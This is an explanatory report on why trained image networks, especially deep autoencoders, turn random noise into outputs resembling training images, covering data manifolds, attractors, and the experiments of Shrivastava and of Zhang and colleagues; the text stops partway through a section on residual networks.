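# Over-generalisation in trained neural networks: why noise can come out looking like the training images

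## Images, noise and what a trained network can do with an unfamiliar input

Over-generalisation is the tendency of a trained neural network to give unfamiliar inputs outputs close to those it learned to produce. The usual example is a network trained only on pictures of handwritten digits. Researchers give it a grid of random pixels, feed the output back in several times, and end up with something that looks like a digit. Shrivastava (2024) named the effect in *Generative Kaleidoscopic Networks*. It is puzzling because the training pictures included no random pixels, so the network had no example of the right response to them. It could have returned the noise unchanged, or turned it into different noise, without doing any worse on the digits. Some networks do this, and much of the research is about which designs and training data lead to each behaviour.

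### Images and networks

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each one is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in 784-dimensional space. Each number is a whole number from 0 to 255, so there are 256 to the power of 784 possible images, a figure with 1,889 digits. Colour images need three numbers per pixel, so the 32-by-32 photographs in CIFAR-10, another standard collection, have 3,072 coordinates.

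A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns one list of numbers into another. It works in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The results form the input to the next layer, and the number of layers is the network's depth. In a fully connected network, every unit receives every number from the layer before. In a convolutional network, each unit receives only a small patch, such as 5 by 5 pixels, and the same weights are used for every patch of the image. A convolutional network can therefore copy any image with one simple rule, which is to output the middle pixel of each patch. Copying is harder for a fully connected network because it needs the right weights for each pixel separately.

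Training adjusts the weights so as to reduce an error. For networks that output images the usual choice is squared error: subtract the target image from the output pixel by pixel, square the differences and add them up. With training inputs x₁ to xₙ, targets y₁ to yₙ and a network f, the total is

Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖²

and gradient descent, the standard training method, lowers it through many small changes to the weights.

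An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input. It often has a narrower middle layer, which forces it to represent the image with fewer numbers than the image has pixels. A denoiser is trained to recover a clean image from a copy with random noise added. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and using a denoiser to remove a little at a time until an image remains.

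It is harder to explain why autoencoders turn noise into something like a training image than why denoisers do. A denoiser is trained to turn noisy inputs into clean images, so its task partly explains why its outputs tend to look clean. An autoencoder is trained only on clean inputs, and a network that returned every input unchanged would do its task perfectly.

### The data manifold

Hardly any of the possible 28-by-28 grids look like digits. The ones that do are close to one another in an orderly way. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* points out that a slightly altered digit is still recognisable as the same digit. Researchers therefore picture the digits as a manifold, a thin, curved region that looks flat from close up. A curve on a sheet of paper is a one-dimensional manifold in a two-dimensional space, and the surface of a ball is a two-dimensional manifold in a three-dimensional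 one. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, define the intrinsic dimension as the number of coordinates needed to describe the region around any point on the manifold. For digits, this is roughly the number of independent ways to alter a digit and still have a digit, such as changing its slant or stroke thickness.

Images in these datasets are estimated to vary in far fewer dimensions than the number of values used to store each image. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, cite estimates of about 14 dimensions for MNIST, out of 784, and about 35 for CIFAR-10, out of 3,072. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimate 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet,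 a large collection of photographs with 150,528 numbers each. Their method measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from a data point. Doubling the search radius multiplies the number of points by about 2 on a curve, 4 on a surface, and 2 to the power of d in d dimensions.

These figures are probably too low. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) uses a trained diffusion model instead. When a noisy point is very close to the manifold, the model's correction moves it back towards the manifold at right angles. The number of independent directions among many such corrections is the number of dimensions that lead off the manifold. Subtracting this from the total number of dimensions gives the dimension of the manifold. By this count the digit 1 has 66 dimensions and the digit 9 has 152. Stanczuk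 and colleagues also tried both methods on artificial images with a known number of adjustable features. At 10 features, the neighbour method gave 8 or 9. At 100 features, it gave between 34 and 40, while the diffusion method gave 98 and 100. Pope and colleagues had tested the neighbour method successfully, but on generated images with at most 10 free features, where it works well.

"Manifold" may also not be the right word. *Deep Learning with Python* describes all valid digits as joined by smooth paths. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) reports instead that common image collections fall into disconnected pieces, roughly one for each class of image, and that the pieces usually differ in dimension. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so if one input yields a 3 and another yields an 8, and the two digits lie on separate pieces, some inputs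 between them must yield outputs that lie outside all the pieces.

Random noise is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the training set, however either dispute is resolved. Dividing each pixel's brightness range into ten steps splits the space of 28-by-28 images into 10⁷⁸⁴ cells. A smooth 14-dimensional sheet passes through roughly 10¹⁴ of them, times some factor for its size and folds. The chance that random pixels land in one of those cells is about 1 in 10⁷⁷⁰, or about 1 in 10⁶³² if the sheet has 152 dimensions.

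### What training leaves open

Squared error measures a network's output only at the training inputs, so functions that differ elsewhere can have the same error. Suppose a network receives one number between 0 and 1 and should return it, with training examples at 0.3 and 0.7. The identity map, which returns every input unchanged, has zero error. So does a staircase that returns 0.3 for nearly every input below 0.5 and 0.7 for nearly every input above it, with a steep climb in between. So does any other curve that passes through the two training points.

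The same holds for images, on a larger scale. A single fully connected layer from 784 pixels to 784 pixels has 614,656 weights. A hundred training images give only 78,400 equations that the weights must satisfy, which leaves more than half a million degrees of freedom. Researchers call a network over-parameterised when it has enough weights to fit its training examples exactly in many different ways.

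More data narrows the range of solutions a network can learn, but doesn't necessarily leave only one. Some pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black in every training digit, so the weights attached to them multiply zero throughout training and never change. These weights keep their random starting values, which affect the output when an input lights up those pixels. *Identity Crisis* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2019) compared three networks trained to reproduce 60,000 MNIST digits: a convolutional network with 20 layers, a fully connected one with 10, and a single fully connected layer. All three did well on the training digits, new digits and blends of two digits, but only the convolutional network came close to reproducing other kinds of pictures. The data and the task were the same for all three, so the difference must come from the design of the networks and the way gradient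 descent acts on each design. Zhang and colleagues call such a built-in preference for one solution over another an inductive bias.

### Where the output can land

Studies of unfamiliar inputs report six kinds of result. The table describes each for an input of random pixels.

| Outcome | What comes out | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | The same random pixels | The output follows the input, whatever the input is |
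| One fixed answer | The same picture every time | A different input makes no difference |
| Training image | A particular picture from the training set | The nearest training image is almost identical |
| New image of the same kind | A digit that nobody drew | It is plainly a digit, yet no training image matches it |
| Blend or average | A blur of several training images | A weighted sum of training images reproduces it |
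| Noise | Random-looking pixels, different from those that went in | It matches neither the input nor any training image |

Some of the rows overlap. If the training set holds a single picture, a network that always returns that picture gives an answer that is both fixed and a training image. With a larger training set, the fixed answer that minimises squared error is the average of all the targets, because the sum of squared distances from one point to many others is smallest at their mean. This average is the optimal constant solution, and in the example with 0.3 and 0.7 it is 0.5.

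"Close to the training images" can mean having a low squared error or lying on the manifold, and the average usually does only the first. The root-mean-square distance from the average to a training image is about 30 per cent shorter than that between two training images picked at random. But averaging the pixels of even two digits seldom gives a valid digit, according to *Deep Learning with Python*. A study that measures only distance could therefore count a grey smudge as a success, even though a person would not see a digit in it.

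Telling a training image from a new image of the same kind requires searching the whole training set for a match. Memorisation means reproducing particular training images, so an output that merely looks like the right kind of image is not evidence for or against it.

Copying is the opposite of over-generalisation as defined here, but specialists in anomaly detection use the same word for copying. To find faulty products or odd readings, they train an autoencoder on normal examples only and flag whatever it reproduces badly. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) gives the example of a digit-trained autoencoder that fails to reproduce a picture of a shoe, which is the result they want. If the network reproduces the shoe well, the shoe isn't flagged. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All*, call this unwanted reproduction "over-generalization", and so does *SCAN*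 (2026), which pairs it with "under-generalization", the failure to reproduce normal but complicated data.

Both usages make sense. In anomaly detection, the network extends its ability to reproduce inputs to ones it should fail to reproduce. Shrivastava uses the word for a network that extends a set of answers to inputs unrelated to them. This report uses Shrivastava's meaning from here on.

### Feeding the output back in

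An autoencoder's output has the same size as its input, so one can feed the output back through the network repeatedly. The effect is easiest to see when the input is a single number, because the network is then a curve on a graph of output against input. Wherever the curve crosses the diagonal on which output equals input, the network returns the input unchanged, and that input is called a fixed point. An autoencoder that fits its training examples exactly has a fixed point at each of them.

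Whether nearby inputs move towards a fixed point depends on the slope of the curve there. Suppose the curve crosses the diagonal at 0.3 with a slope of 0.2. An input of 0.4 is 0.1 too high, and each pass cuts the excess to a fifth, so the outputs are 0.32, 0.304, 0.3008 and so on, approaching 0.3. A fixed point that nearby inputs move towards is called an attractor, and the set of starting inputs that end up at it is its basin of attraction. The staircase with training examples at 0.3 and 0.7 has two attractors. The border between their basins is near 0.5, where the steep part of the staircase also crosses the diagonal. The slope there is greater than 1, so each pass moves nearby inputs further away.

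The identity map runs along the diagonal, so every input is a fixed point and none is an attractor. A constant map is a flat line that crosses the diagonal once, and every input reaches that crossing in a single pass. A curve can also cross the diagonal at a gentle slope where there is no training example, which produces a spurious attractor.

For images, the slope becomes a table of slopes, the Jacobian matrix, which records how each output pixel responds to a small change in each input pixel. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2020), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, give the standard condition that a fixed point is an attractor if every eigenvalue of this matrix is smaller than 1 in absolute value. The eigenvalues are the factors by which the network stretches or shrinks small displacements along the matrix's characteristic directions. Squared error depends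 on the outputs at the training images but not on these slopes, so a perfect fit guarantees that the training images are fixed points but not that they are attractors.

The number of passes matters when comparing experiments. If the slope is 0.9, one pass leaves 90 per cent of the distance between the input and the training example, so the output could reasonably be called a copy of the input. After fifty passes, about half a per cent of the distance remains, and the output is practically identical to the training example.

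## The small demonstrations that named the effect

Shrivastava, at Microsoft Research, published *Generative Kaleidoscopic Networks* in February 2024. Its main claim is that neural networks over-generalise, and do so more as the number of layers grows. The claim mostly concerns deep ReLU networks, whose units replace negative values with zero. Shrivastava also calls over-generalisation a many-to-one mapping, because many different inputs produce nearly the same output.

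The network is a fully connected autoencoder trained with squared error. After training, Shrivastava freezes the weights and runs a procedure called Kaleidoscopic sampling. It starts from random noise z and feeds each output back in:

x₀ = z, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ)

One can also add a little fresh noise at every step. The first few outputs, called the "burn-in", still look unfinished, and the later ones count as samples.

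The training error does not involve noise. *Idempotent Generative Network* (Shocher, Dravid and colleagues, 2024), published at about the same time, also trains a network to return real images unchanged, but it trains the network to turn noise into an output that a second pass leaves unchanged as well. Shrivastava's network has no such training objective, so any digit it produces from noise must come from its design, its starting weights or the way training works.

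### Points on a line

The first experiments use single numbers in place of images. A network with two hidden layers of five units learns to reproduce one training point, 0.5. It then outputs roughly 0.5 for other inputs between 0 and 1. With training points at 0.2 and 0.8, the output forms two flat steps, one at the height of each point. The steps are wider with seven layers than with two, so more inputs produce almost exactly a training value in a single pass.

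Microsoft's page for the work shows a harder case, with training points at −0.8, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 and a network of ten layers with ten units each. The curve again has flat regions around the training points. Shrivastava also tried two-dimensional training points, where a step becomes a patch of inputs with nearly the same output.

For the one-point case, the paper wrongly expects the squared error between input and output to be near 1 away from the training point. A network that always outputs 0.5 has an error of (x − 0.5)², which is never more than 0.25 for inputs between 0 and 1 and averages about 0.08. Even the worst possible output between 0 and 1 would not give an error near 1 for most inputs. At an input of 0.6, for example, the largest possible error is 0.36. An error well below 1 is therefore no sign of anything unusual. The paper also misprints the number of corners of a 16-dimensional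 cube as 2¹¹ = 65,536, where the exponent should be 16.

### Digits, dogs and faces

For MNIST, Shrivastava used ten layers of 500 units. The starting pixels were random values between −1 and 1, and normally distributed noise gave similar results. The sampling ran for 300 steps with added noise of 0.01. Steps 5 to 13 were still part of the burn-in, and by step 300 the outputs were recognisable digits. One starting image became an 8 and later a 6.

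Shrivastava added the noise because a sample could otherwise settle on one digit and stay there. The noise was so small that changing each of the 784 pixels by about 0.01 moves the image a distance of about 0.28, less than switching a single pixel from black to white would. The 8 that became a 6 was therefore either still changing slowly on its way to a fixed point, or at a fixed point with a basin small enough for noise of this size to push the image out.

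The burn-in also matters for the paper's main claim, which is about what a network does to an unfamiliar input in one pass. One pass is enough on the line, but recognisable MNIST digits appear only after several. The digits show that noise can reach attractors in the network that look like digits. They are weaker evidence that one pass brings noise close to the training images.

The colour experiments used 1,000 dog photographs from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The networks had ten layers of 2,000 units each. Sampling from noise again produced pictures like those in the training set. The face images settled sooner and changed more abruptly from step to step. Shrivastava suggests this may be because the manifold of faces is not smooth, so sampling jumps between steps or gets stuck on one sample.

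Memorisation would explain the jumps just as well. A network of this size has roughly 48 million weights, while 1,000 CIFAR-10 images give about 3 million numbers to fit. If such a network made each training picture a separate attractor, sampling would jump from one picture to another and then stop. Four years earlier, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler had described autoencoders that store training images this way, but Shrivastava's 15 references do not include their work. Shrivastava acknowledges having probably missed relevant research.

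The outputs in Shrivastava look like digits, dogs and faces, but they could be either new images or copies of training images. To tell which, we would need to know how close each output is to its nearest training image, and Shrivastava does not report those distances.

### Where sampling did not produce training-like images

Shrivastava also tried convolutional networks, transformers and U-Nets. A transformer divides an image into patches and computes how each patch should influence the others. A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks the image and enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the shrinking layers to the enlarging ones. When each design was applied repeatedly, its outputs converged, but they did not look like the training images.

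This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that convolutional networks easily learn to copy their input, and the shortcuts in a U-Net make copying easier still. If a network nearly copies its input, sampling can stop at an image that looks nothing like the training data. The abstract of Shrivastava's paper is more positive, reporting the phenomenon in these designs "to various degrees". If that means only that the sequence settles down, it does not amount to over-generalisation.

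A second way of sampling gives more direct evidence. Instead of feeding outputs back in, Shrivastava held the network fixed and adjusted a random input x by gradient descent to reduce

(1/D) ‖x − f(x)‖²

where D is the number of values in the input. The search looks for any input that the network returns unchanged. It often succeeded in bringing the error down considerably, yet the image it found did not resemble the training data and sometimes looked like noise. Shrivastava tried this with fully connected networks as well as convolutional ones and transformers, and concluded that the learned manifold was "too vast". Starting from a training image with some white noise added seemed to work better.

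The two procedures can give different results on the same network. Repeated application ends up at attractors, while gradient descent on the error can also stop at fixed points that repel their neighbours, or at inputs that the network changes only slightly. So a network can turn most noise into digits and still return certain noisy images almost unchanged. A random starting point for Kaleidoscopic sampling would seldom be one of these images, so the samples alone would not show that they exist.

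### What the output layer guarantees

All the fully connected networks in these demonstrations end in a squashing function, either a sigmoid, which keeps every output between 0 and 1, or a tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1. On the line, this bound accounts for a good part of the result, independently of training.

A network with a sigmoid gives an output above 0 for an input of 0 and below 1 for an input of 1. Its curve of output against input therefore starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so it must cross somewhere in between. If the curve rises from left to right and crosses only at the training point, 0.5, then every input from 0 to 1 converges to 0.5 over repeated passes, whether the curve is nearly flat or fairly steep. Convergence to the training point in this case is weak evidence of how the network generalises.

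With two training points, 0.2 and 0.8, a curve that fits both crosses the diagonal at each. A curve that starts above the diagonal and ends below it crosses an odd number of times, leaving aside curves that only touch it, so there must be a third crossing. Downward and upward crossings alternate, and on a rising curve the downward ones are attractors. If there are exactly three crossings, the first and third are downward, so at least one of the two training points must be an attractor. A network with unbounded outputs is not constrained in this way and could fit both points with the identity map, which has no attractors.

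The squashing function also flattens the network's response to its input. A sigmoid's slope at output s is s(1 − s), which is at most 0.25 and is 0.16 at outputs of 0.2 and 0.8. To copy inputs near 0.2, the earlier layers would need a slope of 6.25 to compensate, and at an output of 0.01 they would need about 100. Most pixels in a digit are black, so if black is near one end of the output range, the last layer makes the network insensitive to small changes in most pixels.

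The bound explains much less about images. Every possible 28-by-28 picture, including random noise, lies within the permitted brightness range, so the bound cannot explain why the output's pixels form a 6.

The MNIST network's layers are also too narrow to copy most noise exactly, with 500 units for an image of 784 pixels. Around any input, there are therefore at least 284 independent directions in which a small change has no effect on the output. For the colour networks, which have 2,000 units for 3,072 values, there are at least 1,072 such directions. These networks could still return a degraded version of the noise, but comparing them with a network free to copy its input isn't entirely fair.

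### Networks that start out nearly flat

A small network may also give almost the same output for every input before training begins. A sigmoid turns 0 into 0.5, so if the earlier layers start with values near zero, the untrained network outputs about 0.5 everywhere. The training point in the first demonstration is also 0.5, so gradient descent has very little left to do, and nothing in the training error pushes the curve towards the diagonal.

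Some networks give the same output for every input before training begins. Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018), in *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets*, studied ReLU networks in which every unit of some layer outputs zero, so the later layers receive no information about the input. Training can adjust only what comes after the dead layer, and with squared error the output settles at the mean of the targets. If the starting weights are equally likely to be positive or negative and the constant offsets start at zero, a given input has a 1 in 32 chance of making every unit in a five-unit layer output zero. With two such layers, the chance that this happens in at least one is about 6 per cent. With a single training point, the mean of the targets is the training point itself, so a dead network would fit it perfectly and look like an ideal case of over-generalisation.

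The four-point demonstration is stronger evidence in this respect. Its targets have a mean of 0, so a collapsed network would output 0 everywhere instead of four separate steps. Lu and colleagues also put the chance of collapse at 1 per cent for a network of ten layers of ten units, the size used in the demonstration.

Partial flatness is more common, and it complicates the claim about depth. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, calculated how quickly an untrained ReLU network loses the difference between two inputs. They treat the values in each layer as an arrow and follow the angle θ between the arrows for the two inputs. In very wide layers, the angle θ′ after one more layer is given by

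cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

The angle between two unrelated noise images starts at about 90 degrees. Applying the formula once per layer reduces it to 60 degrees after two layers, 36 after seven and 29 after ten. Narrow layers reduce the angle faster, though the extra effect is slight at 500 units per layer.

Deeper networks are therefore flatter from the start, and the wider steps in the seven-layer network could be partly left over from its starting weights. A trained network has to climb from 0.2 to 0.8 somewhere, but the squared error is measured only at the training points, so training may leave much of the region between them as it was. Jakub and Nica found that the starting state can matter after training. They trained 45 network designs ten times each on three image collections, and the designs with the smallest starting angles tended to classify new images less accurately.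 Each run went through the data only once, so longer training might have weakened the link.

### Missing controls and later work

The most useful control would be to repeat the experiments with unbounded outputs. If the steps disappeared, the squashing function would be the likely cause. Each network also needs many runs with different starting weights, including some close to the identity map, to separate the effect of depth from the effect of a flat start. For the images, measuring the distance from each sample to its nearest training image would show how much of the result is memorisation. Those distances would be easier to interpret if compared with the distances from new, real images to their nearest training images.

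Microsoft's *Research Focus* (2024), a blog series on the company's research, called the work "a new paradigm of generative modeling" and said that theoretical explanations and experiments on other kinds of data were under way. But Shrivastava says the samples are no better than those of the best existing generators. The file for the paper's fourth version, released in October 2024, is only 3 kilobytes larger than the third version's 7,448, and the abstract still describes the other network designs as under investigation. No one appears to have independently replicated the work by late 2026.

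The closest later work is *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025), in which Fumero, Moschella and colleagues repeatedly applied convolutional autoencoders with a narrow middle layer. In one experiment, they did this with an MNIST network at successive stages of its training, starting from 5,000 training images, 5,000 new images and 5,000 samples of noise. At first every starting point led to the same attractor, as expected of a nearly flat network. The number of attractors then grew, and those reached from noise became more like those reached from training images. However, the noise was random values in the 128-number middle layer, so the experiment did not test random pixels.

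Fumero and colleagues also measured how closely attractors resemble training images. Across 30 networks trained on digits, clothing and CIFAR photographs, the resemblance was strongest when the middle layer had between 2 and 16 units, and those networks were worse at reproducing new images. Their measure was cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of two images and ignores their overall brightness. A blurred average can score highly on this measure, as can a copy of a training image. For example, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a plain grey square scores 0.89 against any picture whose pixels average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25.

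## Experiments with a single training image

At the 2020 ICLR conference, Zhang and colleagues presented experiments that avoid several weaknesses of Shrivastava's demonstrations. Their networks have no squashing function at the output, and their fully connected layers are at least as wide as the image. The researchers also trained each network on only one image, so it is easy to see whether an output is that image.

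A network can fit a single training image perfectly by learning either the identity map, which returns every input unchanged, or a constant map, which returns the training image for every input. Zhang and colleagues call learning the identity map generalisation and learning the constant map memorisation. The constant map is also the most extreme form of over-generalisation in Shrivastava's sense. With only one training image, however, the experiment cannot show whether the network is returning a fixed answer, a training image or an average of the training images, because all three are the same picture.

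### How the test works

The training image is a 7 chosen at random from MNIST. Gradient descent reduces the squared error over 2,000,000 steps without weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The fully connected networks normally have 2,048 units per hidden layer. The convolutional networks use 5-by-5 filters, which are sets of weights that a layer applies to every patch of its input. Each of their hidden layers produces 128 filtered versions of the image, called channels.

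All these networks are large enough to represent the identity map. ReLU units discard negative values, but a network can preserve them by using two units per pixel. One carries the pixel's value when it is positive, the other when it is negative, and the last layer recombines them. This takes 1,568 units for 784 pixels, or two channels in a convolutional network. So if one of these networks fails to copy its input, it is because training did not find a copying solution that the network could represent.

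After training, Zhang and colleagues gave each network other digits, blends of two digits, pictures of clothing, computer-generated patterns and random pixels. They looked at the output of a single pass, without feeding it back in.

For a numerical score, they mixed the 7 with random pixels in varying proportions. If x̂ is the 7 and r is an unrelated image of random pixels, both scaled to length 1, the test image is in effect

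x = ρ x̂ + √(1 − ρ²) r

where ρ is the correlation between the test image and the 7. It runs from 0, for an unrelated image, to 1, for the 7 itself. They then measured how well each output correlated with the input, as the identity map requires, and with the 7, as the constant map requires. A perfect copier scores 1 on the first measure and ρ on the second, and a network that always returns the 7 scores ρ and 1. The two are therefore hard to tell apart when ρ is close to 1, and the informative results are those for inputs that hardly resemble the 7.

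Like cosine similarity, correlation ignores overall brightness, and Zhang and colleagues note that it is poor at separating sharp images from blurred ones. They repeated the main measurements with squared error and found the same patterns, though they were less clear.

### Fully connected networks

Shallow fully connected networks turn unfamiliar images into noise. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single-layer network reproduces the part of the input proportional to the training image, a 7, and multiplies the rest by its random starting weights. A blend of the 7 and another digit comes out as a 7 mixed with noise, and random pixels come out as different random pixels. Two-layer networks behave much the same way.

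Deep networks tend to output the 7 they were trained on. With ten layers, it appears clearly for every kind of test image, and the tendency is already visible with four. The number of layers matters more than the number of weights. Among networks without ReLU units, a two-layer network with 3.2 million weights behaves more like a single-layer network than a four-layer network with 2.5 million weights does.

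Networks without ReLU units are linear. Multiplying their layers together gives a single matrix, so a deep linear network with wide enough hidden layers can represent the same functions as one layer. Even so, the outputs of deep linear networks are strongly biased towards the 7, while a single layer produces noise. This difference can only come from how the networks train. The effect therefore does not require ReLU units, although networks with them show it at a smaller depth. A linear network without constant offsets cannot be a true constant map, because doubling its input doubles its output. At best, it can produce a 7 whose brightness depends on the input.

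One explanation is that depth favours functions that pass information through few dimensions. Copying every image requires all 784 dimensions, whereas reproducing a single 7 requires only one. The autoencoder analysis in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) supports a more general version. If an autoencoder fits its data using no more dimensions than the data have, it projects nearby inputs onto the data manifold. However, much of this theory concerns networks with the smallest possible weights, and Zhang and colleagues did not penalise large weights.

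Zhang and colleagues also tested how training the second layer affects the outputs of two-layer ReLU networks. When they trained only the first layer and left the second at its random starting values, unfamiliar inputs produced speckled noise. When they trained both layers, the outputs looked more like the 7. Gradient descent changes each first-layer unit's weights only by multiples of the training image, so an input at right angles to the 7 produces the same hidden values as before training. Any 7 in the output for such an input must come from changes in the second layer.

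Those changes carry over to unrelated inputs because ReLU units never output negative values, so the hidden values for any two inputs overlap to some extent. Jakub and Nica's formula for wide, untrained networks gives the size of the overlap. With one hidden layer, a change to the last layer's weights moves the output for an unrelated image about 32 per cent as much as it moves the output for the 7. With nine hidden layers, the figure is about 85 per cent. A deep network trained to draw a 7 for one input therefore begins by drawing it for almost every input. This calculation covers only the last layer at the start of training, and it does not explain the behaviour of the deep linear networks, whose hidden values can be negative.

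The error signal may also fade before it reaches the lower layers, which then stay random and pass on little about the input. Zhang and colleagues checked this by measuring how far each layer's weights had moved from their starting values. In a ReLU network with 11 hidden layers, the weights in the lowest five had hardly changed. But the outputs of networks with only three hidden layers are already biased towards the 7, and all of those networks' layers had changed substantially, so the effect doesn't require a fading signal.

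### Convolutional networks

After training on the single 7, convolutional networks with up to five layers copy almost any image, with some flaws near the borders. The paper's abstract gives a higher limit of ten layers. At intermediate depths, the networks return a kind of degraded copy that shows the outlines of the input, much as an edge detector would. At 20 layers, they return the 7 whatever the input.

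Zhang and colleagues saw the same sequence in two more runs with the 7, and again when they trained on a 3 or a 0 instead. They also trained networks on a single colour photograph from CIFAR-10, once a dog and once an aeroplane. Shallow fully connected networks again produced noise, shallow convolutional networks copied their input, and deep networks of both types returned the training photograph.

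A convolutional network has difficulty drawing a fixed picture such as a 7 because it applies the same filters everywhere, while the picture requires different outputs in different places. Its only information about position comes from the borders, where Zhang and colleagues pad the image with zeros so that the filters have values to act on. A 5-by-5 filter reaches two pixels in each direction, so each layer carries information about the border two pixels further inwards. After five layers, this information has not reached an 8-by-8 block in the middle of the image. If the input is a plain grey square, all the pixels in that block must come out the same, so the network cannot draw the middle of a 7. It takes seven layers for the border to influence every pixel.

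The experiment therefore favours the identity map, which every network in it can represent, whereas convolutional networks with fewer than seven layers cannot represent the constant map. It is still remarkable that these shallower networks copy their input, since they could have learned many other functions, but they fail to return the 7 partly because they cannot represent the constant map. Networks with 7 to 14 layers can represent it but still do not learn it.

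Zhang and colleagues found direct signs that the 20-layer network uses the borders. When they gave it images of other sizes, the 7 changed smoothly and kept its position relative to the corners. In larger images, the pattern grew inwards from the edges over the last several layers. When they skipped the lower half of the network and fed test images straight into the upper ten layers, those layers alone began to produce a 7.

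Other convolutional networks pick up information about location from their borders. In *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues added a small module to networks already trained to classify photographs, to predict each pixel's horizontal position from the network's internal values. Its predictions had a correlation with the true positions of 0.74 for one network and 0.93 for another, compared with 0.01 when the module received only the image. Deeper layers held more of this information than earlier ones, and zero padding provided more of it than other ways of filling in the border.

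### Where the input gets lost

To find out what happens to the input inside a network, Zhang and colleagues fed the MNIST digits through networks trained on the single 7 and tried to classify them from the values in each layer. The classifier compares each test digit with every labelled training digit and takes a vote, giving more weight to those with similar values. If a layer leaves the digits unchanged, the error rate is the same as for the original pixels. If it makes them all identical, the classifier does no better than guessing and gets about 90 per cent wrong.

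In an untrained 20-layer network, the values become useless to this classifier after the sixth layer, because each random convolution blurs the image further. Training has to undo this blurring. In networks of moderate depth, the error rate rises through the lower layers and falls again towards the output, so later layers recover some of the information that the classifier could no longer use. In the 20-layer network, training improves the lowest layers slightly, but the gap between input and output remains, and the upper layers produce the 7 without using the input.

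The classifier is simple, so a high error rate does not prove that information has been lost. The information may still be present in a form that the voting method cannot use.

### Image size, filters and channels

Smaller training images make the constant map more likely at a given depth. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the weights having fewer equations to satisfy when there are fewer pixels. But the centre of a smaller image is also closer to the borders, so the network needs fewer layers to place a fixed picture.

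Filter size has a similar effect. In five-layer networks, the copies become blurrier as the filters grow from 5 by 5 towards 57 by 57, and filters large enough to cover the whole image bias the output strongly towards the 7. Larger filters add weights as well as reach. Varying the number of channels helps to separate the two, because extra channels add weights without extending the reach. These experiments show that having more weights is not enough to make a network memorise. A five-layer network with 1,024 channels has about 79 million weights and still copies its input, while a 20-layer network with 128 channels has about 7 million and returns the 7.

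The size of the receptive field doesn't fully explain the lean towards the 7 either. Five layers of 13-by-13 filters already connect every output pixel to the whole input, but the lean becomes clear only with much larger filters.

Recent experiments with image generators also showed an effect of reach, meaning how much of the input each output pixel depends on. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained variants of a U-Net denoiser on the same 1,000 celebrity faces. Those with more downsampling steps had a wider reach. With four steps, the generator mostly copied training images, with three it made new faces, and with two it made distorted ones. Reducing the number of channels while keeping three steps made the faces blurry, so reach was not the only influence in these experiments either.

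Networks with very few channels also performed poorly in the single-image test. Five-layer networks with three channels reproduced the training 7 but often lost the middle of other images, although two channels are enough in principle. With three channels, results varied erratically with depth, and networks with more than eight layers failed to train. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a bad initialisation is more likely with so few random filters.

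The method of choosing the starting weights affects the results even with 128 channels. All the standard methods tested led shallow networks towards copying, but one of them, Kaiming initialisation, produced badly flawed copies and gave results that were hard to interpret in deep networks. Replacing plain gradient descent with common variants such as Adam and RMSprop also changed the outputs drastically, even though every variant fitted the training image. The depths at which networks switch from copying to producing outlines, and then to producing the 7, are therefore specific to one training recipe.

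### More than one training image

With two or three training images, a constant map no longer fits the data. The networks that had always returned the 7, such as fully connected ones with nine hidden layers and convolutional ones with 20 layers, reproduced each training image correctly and turned unfamiliar inputs into mixtures of the training images. For some inputs, the mixture resembled one training image more than the others.

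These outputs are blends, so the networks did not simply pick the nearest training image. The blends also differ from the clean steps in Shrivastava's one-dimensional demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues judged the outputs by eye and did not measure the proportions of the mixtures.

After training on all 60,000 MNIST digits, the 20-layer convolutional network and a 24-layer version both approximately copied unfamiliar images. The 20-layer network's constant output after training on one image was therefore not caused by an inability to pass the image through its layers or to train the lower ones. Greater depth made a constant output more likely when the training data were compatible with it, but enough data removed this effect.

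Training on more digits did not help fully connected networks copy other patterns, because what such a network learns for one pixel does not carry over to another. In a convolutional network, each stroke and flat area in the training set affects how the network treats similar patches in any picture.

Zhang and colleagues report no results between 3 and 60,000 training images, so their experiments do not show how many a deep convolutional network needs before it starts copying its input, or whether the change is sudden. That range includes the 1,000 photographs that Shrivastava used for each colour experiment.

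### Residual networks and transformers

Many modern networks are residual networks, which have shortcuts that add a block's input to its output, so that the block computes x + F(x). If the weights in F are zero, the block passes its input through unchanged. When Zhang and colleagues added these shortcuts to their fully connected networks, one for every two layers, the networks strongly tended to copy their input instead of returning the 7. The copies were noisier in deeper networks. A likely reason is that each block keeps some of its random starting weights, because one training image cannot correct the block's response to every other input.

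Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, looked at how residual networks come to copy. They trained linear networks of the form

f(x) = (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x

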